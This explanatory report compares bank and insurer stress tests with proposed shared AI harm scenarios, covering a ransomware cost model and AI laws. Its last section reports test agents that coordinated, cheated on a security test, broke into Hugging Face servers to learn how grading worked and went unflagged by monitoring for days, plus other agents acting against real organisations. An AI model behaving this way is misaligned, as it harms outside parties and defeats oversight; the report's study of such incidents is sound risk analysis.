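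The following year, the Federal Reserve's *Exploratory Analysis of Risks to the Banking System* (2025) examined risks from lenders and funds outside the banking system. One scenario assumed trouble among the non-bank financial firms that borrow from banks, during a severe global recession. The other assumed a market shock in which each bank's five largest hedge fund counterparties in the stock markets defaulted.

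Exploratory scenarios make it harder to compare banks with each other and over time. The Federal Reserve published only combined results, so outsiders learned that 31 banks together would survive inflation and recession but not which of them came closest to failing. And because the subject changes each year, nobody can tell from the results whether banks are getting safer. Supervisors see each bank's figures, so they can still compare banks within a year.

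Exploratory scenarios also depend on someone choosing to run them. *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that Cook urged the Federal Reserve in February 2026 to include them. By contrast, Feldberg (2024) told Congress that the Bank of England and the ECB run exploratory exercises every other year. According to the same testimony, the Bank of England paused its usual test in 2024 to work through several scenarios itself and to run a wider exercise with banks and other financial firms together.

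### Searching for bad scenarios by computer

Four extra scenarios cover only a few possibilities, and the people who choose them may all overlook the same thing. *Stress testing with multiple scenarios* (Aikman, Angotti and Budnik, 2024) uses a computer to generate the scenarios. It uses a model of the euro area economy that includes around 90 banks, which together make up about 70 percent of the area's banking sector. In the model, the economy affects the banks, and the banks' lending decisions affect the economy in turn.

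The computer first draws random economic shocks, with sizes and correlations estimated from past data, and slightly varies the model's equations, which are also uncertain. It then calculates how each combination would affect each bank. Finally, the researchers pick out the scenarios in which banks do worst and look at what those scenarios have in common.

The search can show differences between banks that a single scenario would miss. Suppose the computer generates 10,000 futures, and two banks each run short of capital in 300 of them. In the 500 futures that are worst for the banking system, the first bank runs short in 250 and the second in only 50. The two banks are equally likely to run short, but a supervisor has more reason to worry about the first, because it usually runs short when other banks are too weak to take over its customers. The supervisor could not learn this from one recession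 scenario in which both banks lost 3 points of capital.

Supervisors can still build a scenario around a narrative. Aikman and colleagues select the bad futures closest to a chosen narrative, such as a recession with high inflation. Because these futures come from a known distribution, the researchers can estimate how likely they are, which the Federal Reserve cannot do for its severely adverse scenario.

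Simulating this many futures covers only the scenarios that the model can produce, although Aikman and colleagues write that it ensures no scenario is missed. The simulations recombine shocks of kinds that have occurred before, so they might well include a recession with rising rates but will leave out a cyberattack, or a run organised on social media, if no equation describes one.

All the banks face the same 10,000 futures, so the results are still comparable. But the supervisor's model has to run them all, because most banks could not run thousands of scenarios through their own systems. A European test of this kind would therefore lose the detailed knowledge that banks now contribute. The result would also be harder to explain to a bank's directors, who can discuss a recession with 10 percent unemployment but can't plan much around "the lowest 5 percent of simulated outcomes." Aikman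 and colleagues sensibly propose the search as an addition to the ordinary test.

### Starting from the loss

In a reverse stress test, the supervisor chooses the loss and the bank works out what could cause it, instead of calculating the loss from a scenario the supervisor has chosen. The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) describes the largest recent example. The ECB asked each of 110 banks to describe geopolitical events that would reduce its capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points.

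The ECB based the 3-point loss on past crises. Over the past 15 to 20 years, which include the financial crisis and the euro area debt crisis, European banking sectors that lost capital in a given year typically lost about 2.25 to 2.5 points. A fifth of the banks chose a loss larger than 3 points. The ECB let banks assume that central banks changed interest rates, but not that governments provided new support.

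The question has many correct answers. Suppose a bank's capital ratio falls by 0.4 points for each point that unemployment rises and by 0.5 points for each point that interest rates rise. With u for the rise in unemployment and r for the rise in rates, the bank needs a scenario in which:

0.4u + 0.5r = 3

Unemployment could rise by 7.5 points with rates unchanged, rates could rise by 6 points with unemployment unchanged, or unemployment could rise by 5 points and rates by 2. The ECB asked for the scenario most relevant to the bank, which need not be the most likely one.

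The banks' answers varied widely. Military conflict, broken supply chains, sanctions and cyberattacks were among the most common triggers. About a quarter of the banks named a conflict in the Middle East that included the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, and others chose an escalation of the war in Ukraine or tension over Taiwan. Some scenarios were plain recessions, and others had high inflation as well. Interest rates rose in some and fell in others, so no single common scenario could have covered them all.

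The ECB also found that the size of the shocks varied, and some banks needed extremely large ones to lose 3 points. If the first coefficient in the example were 0.1 instead of 0.4, unemployment would have to rise by 30 points. Such a bank may be very safe, or its model may underestimate losses in a bad economy. The ECB can't tell which from the exercise alone, so it has to follow up with each bank.

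Other weaknesses were easier to identify. Some banks wrote scenarios that had no clear connection to their most exposed loans, or assumed that their business would keep growing through a crisis. Several projected a loss of 3 points of capital but almost no change in their cash position. The typical bank began with liquid assets worth 186 percent of what it would need in a month of stress and had 163 percent after a year. Dexia's experience suggests that a bank's lenders would withdraw more funding than these scenarios assumed.

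The ECB also asked the banks how they would respond. Of the 110 banks, 59 percent said they would suspend or cut dividends, 50 percent would reduce or stop new business, 40 percent would sell loans or other assets, and 22 percent would issue shares. Each plan might work for one bank, but if 44 banks tried to sell loans in the same month, they would struggle to find buyers. A cut in new lending by half of the euro area's large banks would probably make the recession worse. The ECB could notice these problems because it could read all 110 plans, which a bank working alone could not do.

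A reverse stress test loses most of the comparability that a common scenario provides. Every bank that accepted the target lost exactly 3 points, so the headline result does not show which bank is safest. The ECB warns against comparing this result with that of the EU-wide test, which uses a stricter method, and will not use it to adjust the guidance on extra capital. Poor work on the test can still count against a bank when supervisors assess its governance, which might affect its binding requirements.

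Banks may also choose a convenient scenario. A bank that suspects its property loans are weak has some reason to write about a distant war instead. The low stakes reduce this temptation, but probably also reduce the effort banks put in. Banks may have resented the exercise less because it replaced a reverse stress test they already had to do for their own capital planning.

### Scenarios for cyberattacks

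A recession harms a bank through its borrowers, whereas an attack or a disaster can stop the bank from working at all. In an attack, someone also intends the harm. Both features make these scenarios more like AI harm than a recession is. In the reverse stress test, 86 of the 110 banks listed cyberattacks among the operational problems that their scenario could bring, and 57 ranked them first.

In 2024, the ECB had directly tested how 109 banks would cope with a cyberattack. The scenario assumed that every preventive measure had failed and that the attack had badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. This assumption avoids a long argument about how likely the attack is or how good a bank's defences are, but it also means that a bank with excellent defences gets no credit for them.

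All 109 banks answered a detailed questionnaire and sent in evidence. The ECB asked 28 of them, chosen to represent different sizes and types of bank, to carry out an actual recovery of their IT systems, and supervisors then visited those banks. The banks had to show that they could activate their crisis plans, inform customers and authorities, work out which services were down, keep the essential ones going by other means and restore their data from backups.

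A capital ratio is of little use for judging how well a bank would recover from a cyberattack. Suppose attackers destroy a bank's records at three in the afternoon, the last clean backup dates from noon, and restoring it takes 20 hours. The bank loses three hours of records and cannot operate until eleven the next morning. Banks set targets for both the length of the interruption and the amount of lost data, and a test can check whether they meet them. If the attackers had been altering records unnoticed for two days, the last clean backup would be two days old, and a bank that met its target for speed could still miss its target for data badly.

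The ECB concluded that banks generally had plans for response and recovery but needed to improve them. Some had to do more to meet their own recovery targets, understand how much they relied on outside technology suppliers and estimate what an attack would cost. Financial losses therefore still matter in a cyber test, but they are secondary. The findings went into each bank's yearly review but did not directly affect the guidance on extra capital.

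Banks' results are harder to compare because questionnaire answers are harder to score than losses, and two banks can describe equally good plans when only one plan works. The recovery exercise provides better evidence, but it is expensive, which is presumably why only 28 banks did it. Those banks also chose the day and prepared for it, which they could not do in a real attack, and attackers prefer holiday weekends.

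The Bank of England ran a pilot cyber test in 2019 and full tests in 2022 and 2024. The tests start from the harm to the public. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which oversees the stability of the financial system, set an "impact tolerance", the longest interruption to a vital service that the economy could bear. For important payments, the limit is the end of the day they are due. In the 2022 test, participants worked through an attack that corrupted data in retail payments.

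That test exposed a problem with the limit. A bank that restarts its payments by the end of the day without being sure that its data are clean may send wrong payments to other banks, which then have to untangle them. The Committee accepted that rushing to meet the deadline could sometimes do more harm than missing it. A supervisor who had only counted how many firms met the deadline would have rewarded the wrong decision. This useful finding came from working through one scenario in detail with the people who would have to make the decision.

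### Insurers' disaster scenarios

Insurers have used common disaster scenarios for longer than banks have used common recession scenarios. Lloyd's of London is a market in which groups of investors, called syndicates, insure large or unusual risks. Since the mid-1990s it has published "realistic disaster scenarios", which include hurricanes in Florida, earthquakes in California and Japan, floods in Britain, terrorist attacks and, more recently, large cyberattacks. For a hurricane, Lloyd's specifies the storm's path and how much damage the whole insurance industry would pay for. Each syndicate then works out its own share.

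The calculation has to include reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves. Suppose a hurricane causes $100 billion of insured damage and a syndicate covers 0.5 percent of it, or $500 million. Its reinsurers pay up to $300 million of losses above the first $100 million, so the syndicate pays the remaining $200 million. If the hurricane caused 20 percent less damage, the syndicate would pay only the first $100 million, half as much. The result therefore depends heavily on how much damage Lloyd's assumes.

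Lloyd's can add up the results across the market only because every syndicate uses the same storm. If many syndicates depend on the same few reinsurers, a disaster that looks manageable for each of them could be dangerous for all.

Syndicates must also report on two events they choose themselves, to reflect risks that the common list misses. A syndicate that insures satellites would learn little from a scenario about a flood in Britain. Lloyd's thus combines a common scenario with something like a reverse stress test, and keeps the results separate so that the common results can still be compared across the market. Bank supervisors could copy this fairly easily, and the stress tests that American banks ran themselves did something similar until 2018.

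The Lloyd's scenarios mostly measure financial losses. Syndicates know the events in advance and have time to calculate, so the exercise reveals little about how they would behave in the first week after an earthquake, when nobody knows the size of the damage. In May 2026, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, tried to test this with a "dynamic" stress test of general insurers. It kept the scenario secret and revealed a series of disasters one at a time over three weeks.

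Revealing the events gradually changes what insurers do. Suppose an insurer has $400 million of capital to spare. The first disaster costs it $150 million, and since it still looks healthy, it pays a planned dividend of $100 million. The second costs $250 million, which leaves it $100 million short. If it had known about both disasters at the start, it would have cancelled the dividend and barely survived. An ordinary stress test shows insurers the whole path at once, so it measures their losses under near-perfect foresight. The dynamic test also measures the effect of deciding to pay the dividend.

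The authority wanted to learn how quickly insurers could estimate their losses, whether their planned responses would work when other insurers tried the same things, and how well it would itself cope as the reports came in. Few stress tests examine the supervisor, although the failure of Silicon Valley Bank is a good reason to do so.

The authority chose to publish only industry-wide results. Every insurer faced the same events on the same days, but their positions diverged with each decision. Two insurers might therefore have ended with the same loss for very different reasons, one because of bad luck in what it had insured and the other because of a bad decision in the second week. The authority can also surprise insurers with these disasters only once, so it will need new ones for the next round. It will then be hard to tell whether insurers have improved or just had an easier three weeks.

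## Shared AI harm scenarios that already exist

The recession scenario given to large American banks comes with five features: a story, numbers that set its severity, a model that calculates the losses, a replacement the next year and a legal duty to take part. AI developers have no scenario with all five, but laws, company policies, risk models and published scenarios of AI's future each supply some of them.

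### Damage thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It covers catastrophic risks, in which an advanced AI model contributes materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The largest developers must publish a document explaining how they assess these risks and review it at least once a year.

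New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after lawmakers agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's April 2025 policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a much higher threshold. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. An incident that killed 60 people could count as catastrophic under California's law but fall far short of OpenAI's definition.

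These thresholds work like the 3-point capital loss in the European Central Bank's reverse stress test. They set how bad the outcome is and leave the developer to imagine what causes it. California's list of incidents narrows the possibilities, but it is closer to a threat model than a scenario because it doesn't specify an attacker, target or sequence of events. One developer might imagine a trained chemist with a laboratory, and another a teenager in a kitchen. Both attackers would fit the definition, but the two developers would test their models for different things.

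The thresholds also don't give a frequency for the harms they describe. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this kind of practice with American aviation rules, under which a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Unlike an aircraft maker under that rule, an AI developer can hardly fail a test that specifies a number of deaths but no probability.

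In practice, developers mostly act on a different kind of threshold, based on what a model can do. If a model passes a certain level in tests, the developer adds safeguards. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a summary of work by the research organisation SaferAI, gives the example of an OpenAI threshold that a model meets if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to make a known biological or chemical weapon. The summary objects that people can interpret such wording differently, and that a company can easily revise the wording when it becomes inconvenient.

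### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further and requires signatories to write scenarios. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Most leading Western developers signed at least its safety chapter, though Meta refused. The chapter names four risks every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer writes its own scenarios, decides their number and level of detail, and then models the risk.

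*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) explains that a developer needs scenarios to avoid missing things that could go wrong, and estimates so that people can weigh the risks against the benefits. The paper suggests that regulators could require developers to do this modelling, have independent experts audit it, and compare the results with a level of risk that society has agreed to tolerate. It leaves policymakers to set that level.

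This would give AI something like a bank test's pass mark, but a pass mark is hard to apply fairly when each developer writes its own scenario. Suppose one developer models an attack on a hospital and estimates the yearly chance at 2 percent, while another models an attack on a national power grid and estimates it at 0.5 percent. The second estimate is lower because the attack is harder, so comparing the two doesn't show which company's AI is more dangerous. If the regulator set the limit at 1 percent, the first developer would fail because it chose a more likely scenario.

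In its reverse stress test, the European Central Bank spotted problems by reading all the banks' plans together. The Commission's AI Office could do the same with the reports it receives from developers. The code contains no common scenario, but the office has sought outside contractors to help model the four risks, and their work might in time produce material that all developers can use.

### A ransomware model, from attacker to damage

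SaferAI has published the most detailed public attempt to get from an AI system's abilities to a sum of money. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, from an amateur who redirects a company's invoices to espionage by a powerful state. Each model multiplies four numbers:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

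Murray and colleagues describe their ransomware model most fully. In it, a group of about ten criminals with roughly $1 million breaks into a business with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its web software. The group copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands money. Murray and colleagues first estimated the damage such groups would cause without useful help from AI.

The estimate starts with an assumed 700 individuals and groups who carry out attacks with rented ransomware. It assumes that about 200 of these are ten-person groups, 40 percent of which attack businesses of this size. About 40 percent of those both steal and encrypt data, and of these, about 30 percent get in through software flaws. That leaves about 10 groups worldwide, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

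They had three rough figures for the number of attempts. The time each attack takes suggested a limit of 150 a year per group. The number of successful attacks in court cases and leaked records suggested about 350 attempts. A group that needs one ransom a month to stay motivated would have to make 400. They settled on 200, giving most weight to the first figure. They assumed a success rate of one in ten for the second figure, but their final estimate is only 6.4 percent. At that rate, the same records would imply nearly 550 attempts, more than the 500 they treat as the top of the range.

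The success rate depends on nine steps, all of which the attackers must complete. Two earlier steps, finding a target and getting the tools, always succeed in the model.

| Step | Chance of success, if the previous step worked |
|---|---|
| Break in | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 70% |
| Map the network | 85% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Collect valuable data | 90% |
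| Stay in contact with the malicious code | 90% |
| Send the data out | 85% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% |

Each of the nine steps has at least a 50 percent chance of success, but the chance that all nine succeed is 6.4 percent. AI could therefore help an attacker most at the steps least likely to succeed. If it raised the chance of running malicious code from 50 to 75 percent and changed nothing else, the overall chance of success and the yearly damage would both rise by half. Making data collection certain to succeed would raise them by only a ninth.

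A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery work and lost business. About 30 percent of victims also pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so the ransom adds $165,000 per attack. The whole calculation is then:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

Murray and colleagues checked the result against the total paid in ransoms. If all ransomware criminals earned as much per person as these groups, they would collect about $600 million a year, which is reasonably close to the $813 million that victims worldwide paid in 2024. This supports the ransom estimate, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the damage, and the check relies on the same guess about how many criminals there are.

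These attacks would probably never count as catastrophic in California. The model implies about 128 successful attacks a year at $0.8 million each. If AI made them ten times as common, the yearly damage would exceed $1 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. A regulator who relied only on the legal definition could miss a large increase in ordinary crime.

### The experts behind the numbers

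To add AI to the model, SaferAI asked cybersecurity experts how each number would change if the attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular test problem. The problems came from the benchmarks Cybench (hacking competition puzzles) and BountyBench (real software flaws that companies had paid people to find). Nine of the 43 experts SaferAI approached took part. Each estimated ten factors at five levels of difficulty, discussed the estimates with the others and then revised them. One expert, who had apparently overlooked the starting figure, put a factor at a third of its value without AI.

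Some of the problems match the factors only loosely. SaferAI linked ransom size to Cybench because some Cybench puzzles involve encryption, but admits that ransoms may have little to do with either benchmark. An expert therefore had to judge what an AI system's skill at a puzzle implies about a company's willingness to pay a ransom.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI only for the ransomware model. For the other eight models, SaferAI used five simulated experts, copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 told to answer as, for example, a malware specialist or an intelligence analyst. When the simulated experts also estimated the ransomware model, their probabilities were on average within 6 percent of the humans', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. Because the model multiplies its factors, the human experts' estimate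 of the total increase in damage was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

According to the simulated experts, the most likely number of groups rises from 10 to 12 with the best AI of October 2025, and to 18 with an AI system that solves every problem in both benchmarks. The most likely yearly damage is about $103 million with the October 2025 AI (5–95 percent range of $9 million to $1.7 billion) and $196 million with the system that solves both benchmarks ($30 million to $2.9 billion).

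The $103 million and the earlier $102 million were calculated differently, so their closeness doesn't show that AI made no difference. The earlier figure multiplies nine best guesses and three other numbers, while the later one is the peak of the distribution of 100,000 random draws from lopsided ranges. When Murray and colleagues compared averages calculated in the same way, the AI of October 2025 increased the damage in seven of the nine models, including this one.

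In the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts thought that current tools might get in a skilled attacker's way, but part of the reduction is probably an artefact. For quantities, the method calculates the average of a range as:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the most likely number of attackers without AI is 10, but it could be as low as 4 or as high as 58, which gives an average of 17. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess of 10 but narrows the range to 8 to 12, the average drops to 10. The model then shows a 40 percent fall in attacks, even though the expert only became more certain. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed the ranges in this way.

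The models also leave out how defenders would respond, and assume that criminals can get round any safeguards on the AI they use. In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, Fabien argued that omissions like these matter more than precision about each step. He expected more criminals to join in if attacks became more profitable, and companies to spend more on defence as losses grew. He suggested showing experts the AI system and asking them directly for the total yearly damage, because they would take such reactions into account.

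SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, that a detailed model shows which step the increase comes from, and that experts who estimate only the total may each have a different attack in mind. The last point is a good argument for a common scenario, whether or not one accepts the model's arithmetic. But Fabien's objection still stands. If experts agree on every step but disagree on the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and the model doesn't show that disagreement. SaferAI hopes to try both methods and use one to correct the other.

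The summary compares SaferAI's work to the first study of nuclear accidents to use probabilities, which American regulators published in 1975 and partly disowned in 1979. But that study had found that small faults contributed more to the danger than the dramatic failures regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 began with small faults. SaferAI describes its own first attempt modestly and advises against basing decisions on the exact figures. The "state of the art" in the models is more than a year old. The figures have no renewal date, and nobody is required to use or update the models.

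This kind of model suits crimes that already happen often enough to be counted. Murray and colleagues intend their general method to cover biological weapons and loss of control as well, but they do not claim it works for harms that spread slowly through society, such as job losses.

### Published AI futures

Other groups describe the whole course of AI development. The best example to compare with climate research is *The future of AI* by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. It contains five scenarios with two endings each. The centre cites the climate researchers' SSPs among its models because they combine stories with numbers. The scenarios are meant to help policymakers see how a policy would hold up in different futures.

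The authors began with 25 factors that could shape AI and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research threefold or whether at least 20 countries and regions sign a binding safety agreement. Nine such questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. They removed the sets they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Ruling out one pair of answers, such as an arms race without automated research, removes 128 of the 512 sets. They grouped the rest into about ten stories, which they revised with help from 20 outside experts.

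The scenario set leaves out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. These futures were considered possible but less useful for planning, so the number of bad endings in the set doesn't indicate how likely a bad ending is.

The scenario writers decided against giving likelihoods because they wanted readers to take each future seriously. But they wrote on the first page of the set that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". The climate modellers were inconsistent in much the same way.

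One ending, called Decentralised Mayhem, comes close to an AI harm scenario. In late 2027 a company releases a powerful model for anyone to download, with protection against misuse. By December researchers have removed the protection. Criminals then use copies of the model to attack retailers, transport networks and town governments, and the American effort to shut down infected computers does billions of dollars of damage. The story has actors, dates and a chain of causes, but an insurer could not work out its losses from it because it does not specify how many companies the attacks hit or for how long. The published numbers cover only the size of the largest AI training runs and the automation of research, whereas the SSPs include population and economic output.

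The set defines large-scale misuse as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or a shift of more than 3 percent in an election result. Under that definition, safeguards would count as sufficient even if an attack killed 100,000 people and did $50 billion of damage.

The stories also go out of date quickly. They were developed from August 2024 to April 2025 and come with a warning that even a month or two can change the outlook considerably. In the Plateau scenario, AI progress has levelled off by late 2026, which did not happen. No date has been set for a new edition. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published its own set in early 2026, in which progress up to 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. These four scenarios are easier to keep up to date than ten detailed endings, but they are even further from describing any particular harm.

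### Test scenarios from real uses

A more practical project starts with what people already do with AI. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) want to make different tests of AI systems comparable, beginning with the test scenario. They work at the American standards agency NIST and at Carnegie Mellon University. They chose financial services for their first attempt, partly because the industry is used to managing risk.

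People in the industry filled in a worksheet about how they use AI. It covered the use, the sector, the people affected, the intended outcome, the good and bad effects, and how to measure success. The uses they listed included writing credit memos, helping call centre staff and filing reports of suspicious payments. A language model then expanded these uses into 107 scenarios in three stages. It wrote titles and short descriptions first, then details such as users and risks, and finally full stories with a purpose for each test. People checked the output after every stage.

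Products tested on different scenarios are hard to compare, and Choong and colleagues say that researchers still don't know how similar the scenarios must be for a fair comparison. The existing scenarios give testers a shared story and a list of possible harms, but no required severity and no way to convert a failure into a loss.

### What each one supplies

| Source | Common story | Stated severity | Loss model | Revision date | Duty to use it |
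|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, only kinds of incident | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | None | Developers review their own policies yearly | Yes, for large developers |
| OpenAI's framework | No | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | Up to the company | Only the company's own policy |
| EU code | No, each developer writes its own | Each developer's own | Each developer's own | Developers review their own frameworks yearly | Yes, for those that sign |
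| SaferAI's models | Yes, nine | Expected yearly damage | Yes | None | None |
| Centre for Future Generations | Yes, ten endings | For misuse only | None | None | None |
| NIST and Carnegie Mellon | Yes, 107 | None | None | None | None |

Common AI harm scenarios exist, but their use is voluntary, and the binding rules for developers don't include a common scenario. Only SaferAI's models have a shared loss model, and they cover only cybercrime and espionage.

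### AI stress tests for financial firms

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that oversees the finance ministry and the financial regulators, published a report on AI in financial services. The committee recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for a market shock caused by AI. More than three quarters of British financial firms were already using AI, and the committee criticised the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA for waiting to see what would happen.

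Such a test would examine companies that use AI rather than the companies that build it, which are the main intended users of an AI harm scenario. A bank could pass because it had a good backup, even if the AI system that failed was badly made.

The test could take at least two forms. In the first, an AI supplier that many banks rely on has a two-day outage. The Bank could measure the result against the time limits for vital services that it already uses in its cyber tests. A bank would stay within the limit if it could check payments for fraud by other means, but might not if it had dismissed the staff who used to do the checks.

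In the second scenario, AI systems at different firms react to the same news in the same way. Suppose one fund's sale of £1 billion of a bond lowers its price by only 0.5 percent. If ten funds use similar AI systems and each sells that much at once, the price falls by about 5 percent, which may cause other systems to sell too. Testing each fund separately would not reveal this effect, so the Bank would need a joint exercise like the one it ran in 2024.

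Later in January 2026, the FCA launched a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change financial services for consumers. It also runs a programme in which firms test their own AI systems with its support. Both may teach the FCA a lot about how firms use AI, but neither tests many firms against the same bad event. When the committee reported, the Bank was already running a system-wide exercise on private equity and private credit.

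For an AI stress test, bank supervisors would also need to know which firms depend on which AI suppliers, and they have not traditionally collected this information. The committee urged the Treasury to use its existing power to designate the main AI and cloud companies as critical suppliers to the financial system, which would let the Bank and the FCA demand information from them directly. Without knowing these dependencies, the Bank could write a scenario in which a supplier fails but would struggle to work out which banks would be in trouble at the same time.

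## Whether the comparison with AI holds

The argument for common AI harm scenarios runs parallel to the one for bank stress tests. If every large developer had to work through the same harmful event, a government could see which of them coped worst and make it improve before anything similar happened. The argument needs five premises:

1. The developers all face the same shock, and it comes from outside them.
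2. Past events show how severe the scenario should be.
3. A loss model can turn the scenario into damage.
4. The issuer can revise the scenario as fast as the hazard changes.
5. Publishing the scenario does not spoil the test.

The first four are roughly true of a recession, and banks and supervisors still argue about the fifth. All five need some changes to be true of AI.

### The same shock from outside

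The Federal Reserve can test 32 banks against the same recession because no single bank causes it, but an AI developer's own product is part of the hazard. Suppose a scenario has an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers. If the issuer specifies what the agent does, a developer whose model would never do it has to plan for it anyway. If the issuer leaves the behaviour open, each developer will fill it in differently and they will no longer share a common scenario.

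Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, add in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that the hazard can adapt. They point out that someone trying to manipulate an AI agent looks for ways around its defences, which an economy does not do to a bank. Past attacks therefore predict future attacks less well than past loan defaults predict future defaults.

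Banks contribute to the recessions in their stress scenarios, since cutting their lending makes a recession worse. Emissions pathways are closer to the AI case, because the governments and companies that use them also produce the emissions. A steelmaker can still use the SSP2-4.5 pathway because its own emissions hardly change the world total. This reasoning is weaker for AI, where one developer's model might be the whole hazard.

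The European Central Bank's cyber test is closer still. It had all 109 banks assume that every preventive measure had failed, so one scenario fitted them all. An issuer of AI scenarios could do the same, but it would lose important information about how well each developer prevents failures. Suppose developer A's agents escape from their test environment in 1 run out of 1,000 and developer B's in 1 out of 10, and each developer stops 90 percent of escapes within an hour. In 10,000 runs, about one of A's escapes would last more than an hour, compared with about 100 of B's. Both developers would get the same score on a test that assumed an escape had already happened.

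For scenarios in which the model itself misbehaves, an issuer therefore needs to measure both how often it does so in a given situation and how well the developer copes afterward. Misuse scenarios are easier because the attacker is an outsider. The issuer can specify the same attacker for every developer, such as an amateur with a set amount of money and three months, and have testers play that role with each developer's model.

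### Past events to set severity from

The Federal Reserve bases the 10 percent peak in unemployment in its stress scenario on a long series of recessions. The best basis so far for a scenario in which AI agents harm outsiders is a single event in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a security test in which each agent has to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than it puts on its public products, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were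 among those 198.

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote it. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was graded. They had already worked out the hidden data by cheating, but expected a second check on how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

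The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that they accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no evidence that they tampered with public models. The security company Elastic adds that the only customer content involved was solutions to security tests, in five datasets. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, two days after the main attack began. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July, and OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in the next day.

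One event can show that something is possible and roughly what it looks like. After the July 2026 incident, nobody can dismiss a scenario with 700 cooperating agents and a nine-day delay as far-fetched. The incident also gives a scenario's issuer real durations, which are hard to guess.

The incident is very weak evidence of how often such break-ins happen. If they happened independently and at a steady rate, one in a year would be statistically compatible with anything from one every 40 years to more than five a year. The rate is unlikely to be steady, because the models keep changing. The incident also sets no upper limit on severity. These agents were looking for how a test was graded, and agents with another aim could have used the same access to do far more harm.

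METR's investigators could not say how much worse the behaviour might have been. OpenAI chose the dates they examined. The agreed questions did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the material in over a thousand very long transcripts.

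Other incidents might add to the record. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* describes a security challenge that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten came from the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about one run in five for Mythos 5, and one in 79 for all the other models together.

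An issuer that wanted a rate of AI break-ins could get very different figures depending on which transcripts it counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 of the company's own transcripts, which found three cases of its models getting into real outside systems. A fourth case turned up in transcripts that search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The frequency was one in 47,000 transcripts in the first search and one in 120 million in the last, mainly because the last included huge numbers of transcripts from work unrelated to hacking.

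It is also doubtful that these incidents belong together. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects that people have lumped together different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out, whereas Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident and AISI had done so on purpose. In every case, he says, nobody was monitoring the agents. On his view, there are three or four kinds of event with one or a few examples each, too few to show a trend in any of them.

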